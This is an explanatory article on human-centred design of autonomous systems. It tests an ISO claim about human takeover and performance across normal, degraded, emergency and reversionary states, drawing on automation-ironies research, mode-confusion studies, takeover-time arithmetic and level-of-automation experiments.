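# Human-centred design of autonomous systems: taking control, and performance in normal, degraded, emergency and reversionary states

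## The claim and the four operating states

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that need little human direction while carrying out a task. Examples include autopilots, driverless taxis, insulin pumps that set their own dose, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Most still depend on someone who supervises them, sits in the driving seat or answers calls in a control room, and who has to act when the machine can't. Ergonomics, which many of its practitioners prefer to call "human factors", is the study of how people work with equipment and how to fit the equipment to them. Its main method for computer-based systems is human-centred design, which means developing a system from its users' tasks, needs and limits, and testing it with them repeatedly.

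Ergonomists drafting an international report on the subject claimed that human-centred design makes it easier for people to take control of an autonomous system and makes the system perform better when things go wrong.

### Where the claim comes from

In 2018 Jonathan Earthy and Downs published an account of a report then in draft at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They listed the benefits of a human-centred approach to robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems. Among them are that people become better able to take control from the automation, and that performance improves in four operating states (normal, degraded, emergency and reversionary) and in the transitions between them.

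This is a sweeping claim, since the four states cover more or less everything that can happen to such a system. The paper has a bibliography, but it cites no evidence for the individual benefits, and Earthy and Downs state that the opinions in it are their own. Those opinions may still be right, since people who have spent careers watching operators struggle with control rooms may well know things they haven't referenced. But a reader who doubts the item on takeover has no cited experiment to check.

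Earthy also had a stake in the matter, since his slides on the draft, *Evolution of Human Factors standards*, identify him as chair of the ISO subcommittee on human-system interaction, which prepared the report. The slides list the risks of ignoring ergonomics rather than the benefits of applying it: compromised safety "through error, delay and violations", a dysfunctional workplace, unrealised benefits, and users who reject the system. They also list the authority to decide or override, and the acceptable delay in a system's response, as matters for a performance standard, possibly a mandatory one. A list of risks is easier to defend than a list of benefits, because an accident can show that a bad interface did harm without showing whether a human-centred process would have produced a better one.

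The finished document is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), Part 810, usually cited as ISO/TR 9241-810. "TR" stands for technical report, which informs and sets no requirements. ISO lists it at 51 pages. Clause 8.2, "Benefits of ergonomics applied to RIA systems" (RIA means robotic, intelligent, autonomous), begins on page 9, and the clause on hazards follows on page 10, so the treatment is short. Earthy and Downs were describing a draft, so their wording is best read as a record of what the drafters believed in 2018, not as a quotation from the published text.

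In its introduction, the published report offers "breadth not depth, and issues not answers" and leaves solutions to future standards. The project team drew on futurology, regulatory work, "astute observers", reports of current and planned products, and its own extensive discussions. This is a reasonable way to collect problems but a poor way to measure the effect of a design method. ISO more or less concedes this in the introduction by calling on ergonomists to do their own research so that they have "a robust evidence base". ISO also asks there what safe state a person can fall back on when an interaction with an autonomous partner fails, but gives no answer.

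A proof of the report defined an autonomous agent as one that operates on its owner's behalf "without any interference" from the owner. Read literally, that definition rules out anyone taking control. In the published ISO text, the agent instead operates "with a high degree of independence".

CEN, the European standards committee, has since adopted the document "without any modification" as *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2022). The broader belief behind it is also still current. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) open *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* by citing the International Council on Systems Engineering, which calls human-centred design "a key factor" in its vision for 2035. They add that failures are more likely when decision times are short, as they are for a person taking over in an emergency. This repetition isn't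 evidence for the claim, but the claim is worth testing because people are still building on it.

### What human-centred design consists of

The method is set out in another part of the same ISO series. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), Part 210 (ISO 9241-210), gives requirements and recommendations for human-centred design throughout the life of computer-based systems, covering both hardware and software. ISO reviewed it in 2025 and left it unchanged. BSI's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, the British standards body's summary, defines human-centred design as an approach to development that aims to make systems "usable and useful" by focusing on users and their needs and by applying knowledge of ergonomics.

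In practice, the approach consists of four activities, which Wolters (2015) sets out for students at the University of Edinburgh in *ISO Requirements for Human-Centred Design*. The example here and below is a car with motorway assistance, which steers between the lane markings and holds the car's speed while the driver supervises.

1. *Understand and specify the context of use.* The team finds out who will use the system, for what tasks and in what environment. The driver may be two hours into a journey, in rain, with a phone within reach.
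2. *Specify the users' requirements.* Wolters warns that this takes more than asking people what they want, and that the requirements must be detailed enough to drive the design and to test it against. Drivers might ask for fewer beeps. The requirement might be that a driver who is looking away notices within two seconds that the car has stopped steering.
3. *Produce a design.* Perhaps the steering wheel vibrates, or a tone sounds, or both.
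4. *Evaluate it with users, and modify it.* The team puts drivers in a prototype, takes away the lane markings and counts how many notice. If too few do, the team goes back to whichever earlier activity went wrong and repeats the cycle.

ISO 13407, the 1999 forerunner of the standard, attached four principles to these activities: active involvement of users and a clear understanding of their tasks, a suitable division of functions between users and technology, repeated revision of the design, and a team drawn from several disciplines (ISO, 1999). The division of functions matters most for autonomous systems because it entitles a human-centred team to ask whether the car should steer at all if it is going to stop doing so at short notice. The method therefore applies to the degree of automation (how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine performs) as well as to displays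 and alarms.

The standard describes a way of working and does not prescribe any particular display, alarm or handover procedure, which complicates every test of the claim. An experiment can show that a vibrating steering wheel gets drivers' attention sooner, but it can't by itself show that the four activities would have led a team to fit one, or that a competent engineer who had never heard of the standard would not have done so anyway.

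### The four states

An operating state is a system's condition, defined by what the automation can do and what the situation demands.

In the **normal** state, the automation works as intended in conditions it was designed for. For example, a car steers and holds its speed on a dry motorway with clear markings. In the **degraded** state, the automation still works, but with reduced functions, accuracy or information. Where the markings are worn at roadworks, for example, the car stops steering but still holds its speed. In the **emergency** state, harm is imminent and someone or something must act quickly, such as when a vehicle is stationary in the lane ahead. In the **reversionary** state, the automation is unavailable and people do the task by other means. If the driver has switched the assistance off or it has failed completely, the driver steers, brakes and accelerates without it.

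The border between the normal and degraded states is harder to find on the road than to define. Frizell et al. (2024), writing about ships, point out that an autonomous system works unaided only inside certain limits, "whether or not these limits are known in advance". Beyond them it may not work as intended, or at all, and somebody outside the system has to step in. A driver who doesn't know how worn the markings must be before the automated steering stops working can't tell how close the car is to that point.

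States can also overlap. Normal, degraded and reversionary describe how much of the automation is working, while emergency describes the situation and can coincide with any of the other three. If the stopped vehicle appears at the roadworks just after the car has stopped steering, the car is in a degraded state and an emergency at once. There are therefore six combinations (three conditions of the automation, each with or without imminent harm). A careful study reports which of them it tested, because the finding that "drivers coped with the emergency" means something different depending on whether the car was still steering.

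In aviation, "reversion" often means that the automation drops to a simpler control mode and keeps working, which is a degraded state under the definitions above. A pilot who reads that performance improves in "reversionary states" may therefore picture an aircraft with some of its automation still running. Under those definitions, the term in Earthy and Downs's list refers to people doing the job without automation.

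### Transitions and takeover

A transition is a change from one state to another, planned or unplanned. The car can go from each of the four states to any of the other three, which makes twelve directed transitions. We count each direction separately because losing the steering and getting it back are different events for the driver.

| From | To normal | To degraded | To emergency | To reversionary |
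|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | – | Markings fade; the car stops steering but holds its speed | A stopped vehicle appears while everything works | Driver switches the assistance off before the exit |
| **Degraded** | Markings return; the car steers again | – | With nobody steering, the car drifts towards the barrier | Driver tires of half the assistance and switches it off |
| **Emergency** | The obstacle moves away; the assistance carries on | The danger passes, but spray from the road has blinded the lane camera | – | Driver brakes hard, which cancels the assistance, and drives on by hand |
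| **Reversionary** | Driver switches the assistance on | Driver switches it on where the markings are poor; only the speed control engages | A stopped vehicle appears with the assistance off | – |

Some of these transitions involve a takeover, in which a person assumes control that the automation held. The takeover can be partial, as when the driver starts to steer but leaves the speed to the car. It can follow a takeover request, the automation's signal that a person must assume control, or the driver can decide to act without one. The difficult case is a silent failure, a loss of function that the automation does not signal. If the car stops steering without warning, the driver may notice only when it drifts towards the next lane. A transition into an emergency need not involve a takeover if the car brakes by itself in time.

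The time budget for taking over is the time between the first usable warning and the moment when it is too late to act. It is shorter than the time to impact. For example, suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, and the warning comes 200 metres before the stopped vehicle. At constant speed, impact is 6 seconds away. But a car braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, needs v²/2a = 33.3²/14, or about 79 metres, to stop. Braking must therefore begin within the first 121 metres, which the car covers in about 3.6 seconds. In that time the driver has to notice the warning, look up, work out what is happening and move a foot to the brake. Drivers who have lost track of the car and the road around them, whom ergonomists call "out of the loop", start at a disadvantage.

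When nobody takes over, the outcome depends on the fallback, meaning what a person or machine does when the automation can no longer perform its task. In the motorway car, the driver is the fallback. A driverless car needs its own, which usually aims for a minimal risk condition, the stable and usually stopped state that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue. *Beyond Fail-Safe*, an article on the software developers' website DZone, illustrates how this differs from degraded operation. A vehicle with a tolerable fault might keep doing its job in a degraded state, capping its speed at 35 mph and doubling its following distance. If the fault is severe or permanent, the vehicle gives up the job in an orderly way by moving to the shoulder, stopping and informing the emergency services.

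### What would count as evidence

The claim is about cause and effect, so testing it calls for a comparison. Two teams would build the same automation, one following the activities in ISO 9241-210 and one not. Users would be randomly assigned to one of the two versions and would face all four states and the transitions between them, some with warning and some without. If the human-centred version did better throughout, that would be very strong evidence for the claim. But the test would require paying for the system twice, and one pair of teams would probably not be enough, since one team might have better engineers.

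Cheaper tests compare features by varying the display, the warning or the degree of automation, holding the automation otherwise constant, and measuring what people do. Their results bear on the claim to the extent that a human-centred process would tend to find the feature that performed best, for instance because it came out of trials with users. This is a matter of judgement, and it is easy to be too generous. If researchers call every successful design "human-centred" after the event, or say after every failure that the team can't have followed the method properly, no result can count against the claim. They can avoid both errors by recording what the designers did before they measure how the design performs.

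"Performance" also needs to be defined separately for each state. For the motorway car, it might mean steady lane-keeping in the normal state, noticing the lost steering in the degraded state, avoiding the collision in the emergency state, and driving skill in the reversionary state. Takeover has at least two measures, speed and quality, and a driver can do well on one but badly on the other, for example by grabbing the wheel in one second but swerving into the next lane.

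The evidence needed to refute the claim depends on how literally one reads it. Earthy and Downs's list includes every state and the transitions too, so on a literal reading a single well-measured exception is enough. The most likely exception is a trade-off between states. A team might test its assistance with drivers repeatedly and make it smooth and pleasant in the normal state, with the result that drivers stop watching the road and do worse when the stopped vehicle appears. A defender could fairly reply that the team should have tested the emergency as well, but then the benefit depends on which states the team thought to test. On a looser reading, where human-centred design merely helps on balance, one exception would be weak evidence, and refuting the claim would take a series of decent comparisons in which the method made no difference or made things worse.

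## Theory: why taking over is hard and what design can change

Theory suggests which design features should help, in which operating states and how, but it can't prove that human-centred design works. Most of this theory concerns systems in which a machine does the task while a person stands by to take over.

Billings (1991) proposed an influential set of remedies in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum prompted partly by accidents in which pilots and automation had worked against each other. Billings starts from the axiom that the pilot is responsible for the flight and so must be in command. A pilot can't command without being involved, or be involved without being informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably so that faults stand out from normal behaviour. Because people fail too, the automation should monitor the pilot,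 and each needs information about what the other is trying to do. These principles are based on reasoning rather than experiments, but each addresses a fairly specific problem.

### Skills that fade

Discussions of those problems usually start with Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants. Bainbridge begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. That usually includes taking over when the automation fails.

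Taking over from automation is harder than ordinary manual control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects, so the process swings around its target. Skill in timing and sizing corrections fades without use. An operator who has spent a year watching may therefore control the plant like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy control. Something has usually gone wrong with the process by the time the operator takes over, so the task requires more skill than average even though the operator's skill has declined.

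People also forget knowledge they don't use, and they learn how a plant behaves largely by controlling it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the supervisors of her day, most of whom had once run their plants by hand, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire.

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or time on a simulator where that is impossible. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also have to learn general strategies. The most reliable automation gives operators the least practice, so it may need the greatest spending on training.

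Billings's principle of involvement only partly covers this. He allows that a pilot can be involved by managing the automation, which keeps the pilot's attention on the flight but involves no manual flying. Commercial pressure is a further obstacle. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report on their studies of airline pilots, Woods and Sarter (1998) found that this pressure led people to use improvements in training to shorten courses instead of producing better pilots.

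Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and from plants she knew about, without running an experiment of her own. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three domains to see where her ironies persisted. Their persistence fits the theory but is little evidence of how large the problem is. Billings took the problem seriously, but he also pointed out that accident rates in United States air transport had stayed level or fallen during ten years of flying highly automated aircraft with two pilots. So the ironies may describe real drawbacks of automation that are smaller than its benefits.

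### Losing track of the situation

A person who only watches also loses track of what is going on. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

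An operator who notices a problem still needs time to understand the state of the process. Bainbridge described manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once has not had that time and must act on very little information.

The common vocabulary for this comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who divided awareness of a situation into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, use her scheme to analyse accidents. In the car with motorway assistance, the driver has to see the stationary vehicle, realise that it is in the same lane and that the car isn't slowing, and foresee a collision.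 A warning tone directly helps with the first of these, but the driver still has to work out the rest.

Even perception can be difficult. Johnsen and Park cite an analysis of 23 accidents involving oil and gas supply ships, in which poor perception was a cause of 13. Such figures need care because investigators usually infer the loss of awareness from the accident it is supposed to explain. Johnsen and Park also warn against using "loss of awareness" as a polite way to blame the operator.

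Billings's answer is to keep the pilot informed and able to monitor, but not simply by displaying more. He thought that too much information could isolate pilots from the aircraft, since overloaded people fixate on one thing and miss the rest. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) reports that Endsley advises automating the gathering of information in preference to the choice and execution of actions. Laboratory experiments on the degree of automation can test this advice.

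Bainbridge suggested that a very good display could make things worse. An interface that is ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop. Operators may also learn less about a process if the display is so clear that they never have to think about it, and those who have learned to depend on computer displays will have difficulty if the displays fail in an emergency. This is one way that improving performance in one state could reduce it in another. She endorsed the suggestion that the main readings should reach the operator through direct wiring, with the computer supplying the detail.

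### Mode confusion

Complex automation has modes, which are settings that change what it does and how it responds to input. A mode error occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Suppose a light touch on the brake cancels the motorway assistance. A driver who brushes the pedal without noticing that the assistance has switched off may wait for the car to slow behind a lorry, even though it will no longer do so automatically.

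Woods and Sarter argue that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a system whose response depends on it. The risk grows when the automation's internal logic or a sensor reading can change the mode without a direct command. In these cases, the person lacks mode awareness, meaning knowledge of which mode the automation is in and what it will do next.

Their evidence came from surveys, incident reports and simulated flights. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had earlier collected studies of how pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that handles most routine navigation. A consistent finding was that crews discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and rarely from the displays that showed the automation's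 status. By then the crew had lost some of the time available for recovery.

Two of Billings's principles are that automation should be predictable and that people should know its intent. Woods and Sarter turned these into requirements for displays. A display should draw attention to changes of mode, show what the automation will do next, and let a pilot see at a glance that something looks wrong. They used the moving map as a model because it shows the route ahead as well as the aircraft's position. They thought an equivalent for climbs and descents would be much harder to design. Telling pilots to watch the existing mode labels more carefully generally didn't work.

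Transparency is how far an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Woods and Sarter set a demanding test for displays, which is whether they help people notice things they weren't looking for. An accurate label in the corner of a screen can still fail that test. The problem also extends beyond aircraft. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* applied Billings's framework to nuclear power plants because pilots had made errors when they didn't fully understand what their automation was doing in every mode.

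### Automation that masks a fault

Automation can also hide a growing problem by coping with it. Suppose ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft and reduces its lift. The autopilot moves the controls to keep the wings level, and corrects further as more ice forms. As long as it succeeds, the aircraft flies straight and the crew see little that is unusual. Eventually the autopilot reaches the limit of the correction it can apply. The crew then take over an aircraft that is badly out of balance, with no time to find out why.

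Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy transfer of control" and report that the general problem had contributed to several incidents and accidents, including some involving icing and engine trouble. Billings cites a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco, on which nobody had noticed that the automation was working at its limits.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of the masking. Suppose an autopilot can apply up to 10 units of correction and the disturbance grows by 1 unit a minute. If the crew learn of the trouble only when the autopilot disengages at its limit, they have no warning and must correct for all 10 units themselves. If a display draws their attention to the autopilot's effort at 5 units, they have five minutes to investigate and can take over while the aircraft is still fairly manageable.

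The remedy is to show how hard the automation is working. Woods and Sarter compared the automation with a human co-pilot, who would mention that the aircraft was getting difficult to hold. They wanted displays to indicate when the automation is having trouble, taking extreme action or approaching its limits. A single alarm threshold works poorly because designers tend to set it too early or too late. A sound that plays whenever the autopilot adjusts anything would be worse, because crews would learn to ignore or want to silence it. Woods and Sarter recommended feedback that increases in stages, and testing prototypes to find out how much is too much.

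Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". This conflicts with engineers' instinct to make performance decline gradually. A supervisor may not notice a failure when performance declines smoothly, and if the system keeps working in a degraded state, the supervisor may have less time to deal with the emergency that follows.

### The takeover condition

The four problems fit into one inequality. A takeover can succeed only if

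time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time budget

Poor vigilance slows noticing. Losing track of the situation, or being mistaken about the mode, slows understanding. Faded skill makes the action slower or clumsy. A masked fault instead shrinks the time budget. In the motorway example, the budget was about 3.6 seconds. A driver who needs 0.8 seconds to notice the warning, 1.5 to understand it and 1.0 to brake uses 3.3 seconds and stops in time. If confusion about the mode adds half a second, the same driver hits the stopped vehicle.

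The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a driver can act promptly and do the wrong thing. The three steps can also overlap. Many people would start braking before they fully understand the situation, and adding up three separately measured times would then overestimate how long they need. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) adopts a definition of meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". The inequality makes this phrase less vague, since a timeframe is adequate if it satisfies the inequality.

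The time people need to take over varies greatly with the task. Johnsen and Park suggest that an operator needs between 2 and 10 minutes to deal with an unexpected situation. The lower figure comes from the pilots who ditched an Airbus in the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had disabled both engines. They took about two minutes to decide what to do, which Johnsen and Park regard as exceptionally fast. The upper figure comes from an alarm guideline that allows six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes. Both figures are weakly supported, because the first rests on a single case and the second reflects a manageable workload, not a measurement of how long people take to understand an alarm. Johnsen and Park exclude driving, which they consider a more structured task, so the times for drivers have to come from simulator and test-track experiments.

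If people can't meet the condition, designers have to change the system. Bainbridge set out the options according to how quickly the failure develops and the cost of stopping.

- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- Where the process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- With less time than that, heavily practised responses may buy some, but operators have to rehearse them often on a realistic simulator. If there are too many actions for the time available, the machine should perform some of them.
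- Where a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do. If nobody can build one and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

The last option matters because it limits what designers can expect an interface to achieve. If a task takes five seconds and the design gives people only two, no display can make up the difference.

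### Why averages mislead

The important measure is the proportion of drivers who need longer than the time budget to take control, rather than the average time, because each driver either takes control in time or doesn't.

A study that reports only average takeover times can recommend the wrong warning. In an invented example, two warnings are each tested on 100 drivers, who have 3.6 seconds to take over. With the first, 90 drivers take 2 seconds and the other 10 take 5, for an average of 2.3. With the second, every driver takes between 2.7 and 3.3 seconds, with an average of 3. Ten drivers crash with the first warning and none with the second, even though the first is faster on average.

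Adding up the average times for the separate steps gives the right average for the whole takeover, but it can hide the slow cases. Suppose the times for noticing, understanding and acting each have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. If the three times are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total is about 0.87 seconds. If the same people are slow at all three, as a drowsy driver probably would be, it can reach 1.5 seconds, and many more drivers will run out of time. The time available also varies, because a stopped vehicle may be visible from half a kilometre away or hidden just round a bend.

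Rare failures are also hard to find in small studies. If 30 drivers try a warning and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would be far too high for a car on sale to the public.

This reasoning favours designs that help the slowest people most and so make takeover times less varied. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a recent successor to *Ironies of Automation*, raises a reasonable objection to taking that aim too far. It criticises human factors specialists for habitually treating human variability as a liability to control through training, procedures, design and automation. It argues that few of those solutions would work if people didn't vary what they do. The two positions are compatible if we separate how long people take from what they try. A designer can aim for everyone to notice a fault within two seconds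 without dictating what they do about it.

### Counting every state and transition

Whether automation helps or hinders can depend on the state. Billings noted that cockpit automation may reduce workload when it is already low, during cruise, and increase it when it is already high, during climb and descent near airports. Bainbridge described an experiment in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather but more when the aircraft had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think. A test in one state therefore can't show how a design performs in the others.

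In this invented example, two designs each run for 1,000 hours, with 990 hours in the normal state, 10 in the reversionary state, and 20 transitions. Points measure loss of performance, so fewer is better.

| | Amount | Design A, loss per unit | Design A, total | Design B, loss per unit | Design B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hours | 990 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| Reversionary hours | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
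| Transitions | 20 | 1 | 20.0 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| **All** | | | **31.9** | | **20.9** |

Design B is clearly better overall, although it is 20% worse in normal operation, which takes up 99% of the time. Perhaps it makes the operator confirm certain actions, which is a nuisance on most days but keeps the operator in touch with the process. A team that tested only normal operation would choose design A. Woods and Sarter saw something similar in practice. Developers meant to design for users, but they ran usability tests late, after the technology had fixed most of the design. Woods and Sarter concluded that such intentions can still lead to technology-centred systems.

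Transitions take up almost no time but account for nearly two thirds of design A's losses. If the hours stay the same, design A ranks ahead only with at most one transition in the 1,000 hours.

A full account of a real system needs sixteen rows, one for each of the four states and the twelve directed transitions between them. A planned handover before a motorway exit will lose far fewer points than a silent failure in the fast lane. Somebody also has to decide how many points a collision is worth compared with an hour of mild annoyance, a value judgement that experiments cannot settle. If the claim is taken literally, design B would be a counterexample despite its advantages.

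### Two disagreements about how much to automate

Ergonomists broadly accept these mechanisms but disagree about what to do, including whether partial automation should exist at all. Under Young and Stanton's "cliff-edge" principle, designers should hold automation back and keep a person in active control until it can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then go straight to full automation. They object to partial automation because it is good enough for people to rely on, but people must still take over when it fails.

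They would still use the technology in the meantime. A car that can measure the distance to the vehicle ahead could warn the driver that the gap is closing too fast, and leave the driver to brake. The driver never gives up control, so doesn't have to take it back. They also exempt small tasks that need little conscious thought, such as traction control, and tasks beyond human ability, such as stabilising certain fast jets.

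The main argument against them, which they acknowledge, is that waiting could mean more deaths. They cite modelling which suggests that introducing automated cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such models may leave out the harm that partial automation does to human performance, and that driver support can deliver some of the benefit anyway. This is plausible, but they don't quantify either effect. Also, no machine is perfectly reliable, so applying the principle strictly would postpone full automation forever.

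In the invented example, a design with no handovers, in which a person does the task by hand for all 1,000 hours, beats design B only if it loses less than about 0.021 points an hour. Design B's operators lose 0.1 points an hour when they work by hand, so constant practice and good support would have to cut that loss to about a fifth. That may be possible, because design B's operators are out of practice, but it would be hard to achieve.

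Woods and Sarter object to all-or-nothing arrangements for a different reason. If a system is either fully automatic or fully manual, a person can intervene only by taking over completely, and so loses the machine's help in the middle of a deteriorating situation. Woods and Sarter would rather let people redirect the automation while it keeps working. Young and Stanton's cliff-edge principle would avoid such takeovers only if the machine never failed. Real machines do fail, and people who have stopped doing the job will sometimes have to take it back. Billings also held that a fully autonomous system is by definition not human-centred, because people have no critical role in it. By his definition, the cliff-edge principle stops being human-centred once it produces a fully autonomous system.

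The other dispute is over whether more automation has to mean less human control. Traditional scales of automation run along a single line from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can gain automation only by losing human control. In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman replaced the line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a system can be high on both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can override the settings. An airbag is rightly high on automation and low on human control, because nobody could trigger one by hand in time. A bicycle is the reverse, and a music box is low on both.

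Shneiderman is also wary of describing machines as teammates. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, counts him among the critics who fear that the idea of "teaming" could lead to a loss of human oversight. Xu replies that collaboration is acceptable as long as people keep the leading role and final authority. Liu and Xu, who cite Shneiderman among others, write of a "balance" between autonomy and human dominance. That word suggests that more of one means less of the other, an assumption Shneiderman's two axes were meant to remove.

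The framework is a useful correction because designers who follow it look for controls that leave people in charge of a highly automated system. It shows that high automation and human control can be combined, but not that this is possible for every task. The photographer has plenty of time, and the worst outcome is a bad picture. A driver may have complete authority over the car and still be unable to use it within 3.6 seconds. Shneiderman's position therefore looks strongest where people have plenty of time or mistakes are reversible, and Young and Stanton's where a person must resume a fast, continuous task at short notice.

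### Predictions that evidence can test

1. **Supervisors should do worse than people in active control when the automation fails, and the gap should be widest for silent failures.** If people who have only been watching take over as quickly and as well as people who were already doing the task, the out-of-the-loop account is wrong or unimportant.

2. **Displays that show the automation's effort, mode and next action should help mainly in degraded states and in transitions.** An equal improvement in every state would suggest that the new display is simply easier to read. No improvement in transitions would count against Woods and Sarter's remedy, though not necessarily against their diagnosis.

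3. **Good warnings should help the slowest people most.** To check this, a study has to report how many people exceeded the time budget. A faster average with the same number of failures would be a failed prediction.

4. **Performance in the reversionary state should depend on recent practice by hand.** Better displays should not fully make up for lost practice, especially in tasks that need fine timing.

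5. **Some features that people like in the normal state should make other states worse.** If careful tests across all the states kept failing to find such a trade-off, the literal version of the claim would look much stronger than it does on theory alone.

6. **If the cliff-edge principle is right, automation that does most of a task but still relies on a human fallback should produce worse overall results than either manual control with good support or full automation.** If Shneiderman is right, a highly automated system with well-designed controls should be able to match or beat manual control overall, with its handovers included in the count.

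## Laboratory experiments with plant operators and other supervisors

If people lose track of a process when they only supervise it, then those with more automation should cope worse when the automation fails. Experimenters can test this by giving people the same task with different amounts of automation, letting it run smoothly for a while and then making something fail.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris ran an experiment in which an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, helped participants with a navigation task. They varied how much control participants kept while the program was working. When it failed, participants who understood the situation poorly took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control lost less of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss most likely occurred because participants had shifted from actively working out answers to passively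 receiving them. Because the experiment measured decision time, its result mainly concerns how long people need to understand a situation and is little evidence about the loss of manual skill.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment that compared a range of levels of automation on a task where the situation kept changing. More automation went with better performance while it was working and better situation awareness, but also with higher reported workload. It made almost no difference to how well people performed after a failure.

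### The trade-off across 18 experiments

Experiments in this field are small and their results often conflict, so several researchers combined them. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

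The meta-analysis tested for an expected pattern named the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. In this pattern, both the benefit of automation and people's poor response to its failure grow with the degree of automation. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, slides for a talk at NASA, starts the argument from three points: automation helps, it can fail, and people may respond poorly when it does.

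The researchers ranked a system as more automated if it covered later stages of a task or did more of the work within a stage. The four stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the car with motorway assistance, these would be detecting the vehicle ahead, working out that the gap is closing, deciding to brake, and braking.

The original experiments rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. It ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau). A value of +1 means that the outcome score rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step. Conditions that did not differ significantly counted as tied.

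| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average correlation | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The benefit in the normal state is well supported, but the harm after a failure is less certain. The p-value for the harm was 0.03 on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06. A one-tailed test is defensible here because theory makes a clear prediction, but five of the nine experiments had results in the expected direction, which is not overwhelming evidence.

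The rankings also leave out the size of the loss. If people took 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 seconds to recover under three degrees of automation, and all the differences were significant, the correlation would be the same as if they had taken 3, 30 and 300 seconds. Coding small differences as ties also means that an experiment too small to detect anything counts the same as a large one that found nothing.

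The most practical finding came from six experiments that compared automation on either side of the step from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, which fits the advice, described earlier, to automate the gathering of information before the choice of actions. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. The correlation therefore adds little to the theoretical case for the advice, though the advice may well be sound.

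Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, with no sign of a safe middle level, so a design team can't automate half of a task and assume that its operators will keep track of the rest.

### Nuclear operators who did not show it

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that any of this applied to professionals doing realistic work. Writing about levels-of-automation models, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not predict behaviour in the other. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they then reanalysed four experiments conducted in nuclear simulators.

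In the oldest experiment, from 1998, experts had sorted six plant scenarios into those with high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. The devices included controllers that hold a temperature or pressure steady, interlocks that block dangerous actions, and programs that switch on groups of components in sequence. Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any classification, depending on whether they counted or timed the devices' actions and how they allowed for manual work. If nobody can say how automated a whole plant is at a given moment, a rule that relates performance to the degree of automation will be hard to apply there. The problem is smaller for a single aid with a few settings, because people can rank the settings quite easily.

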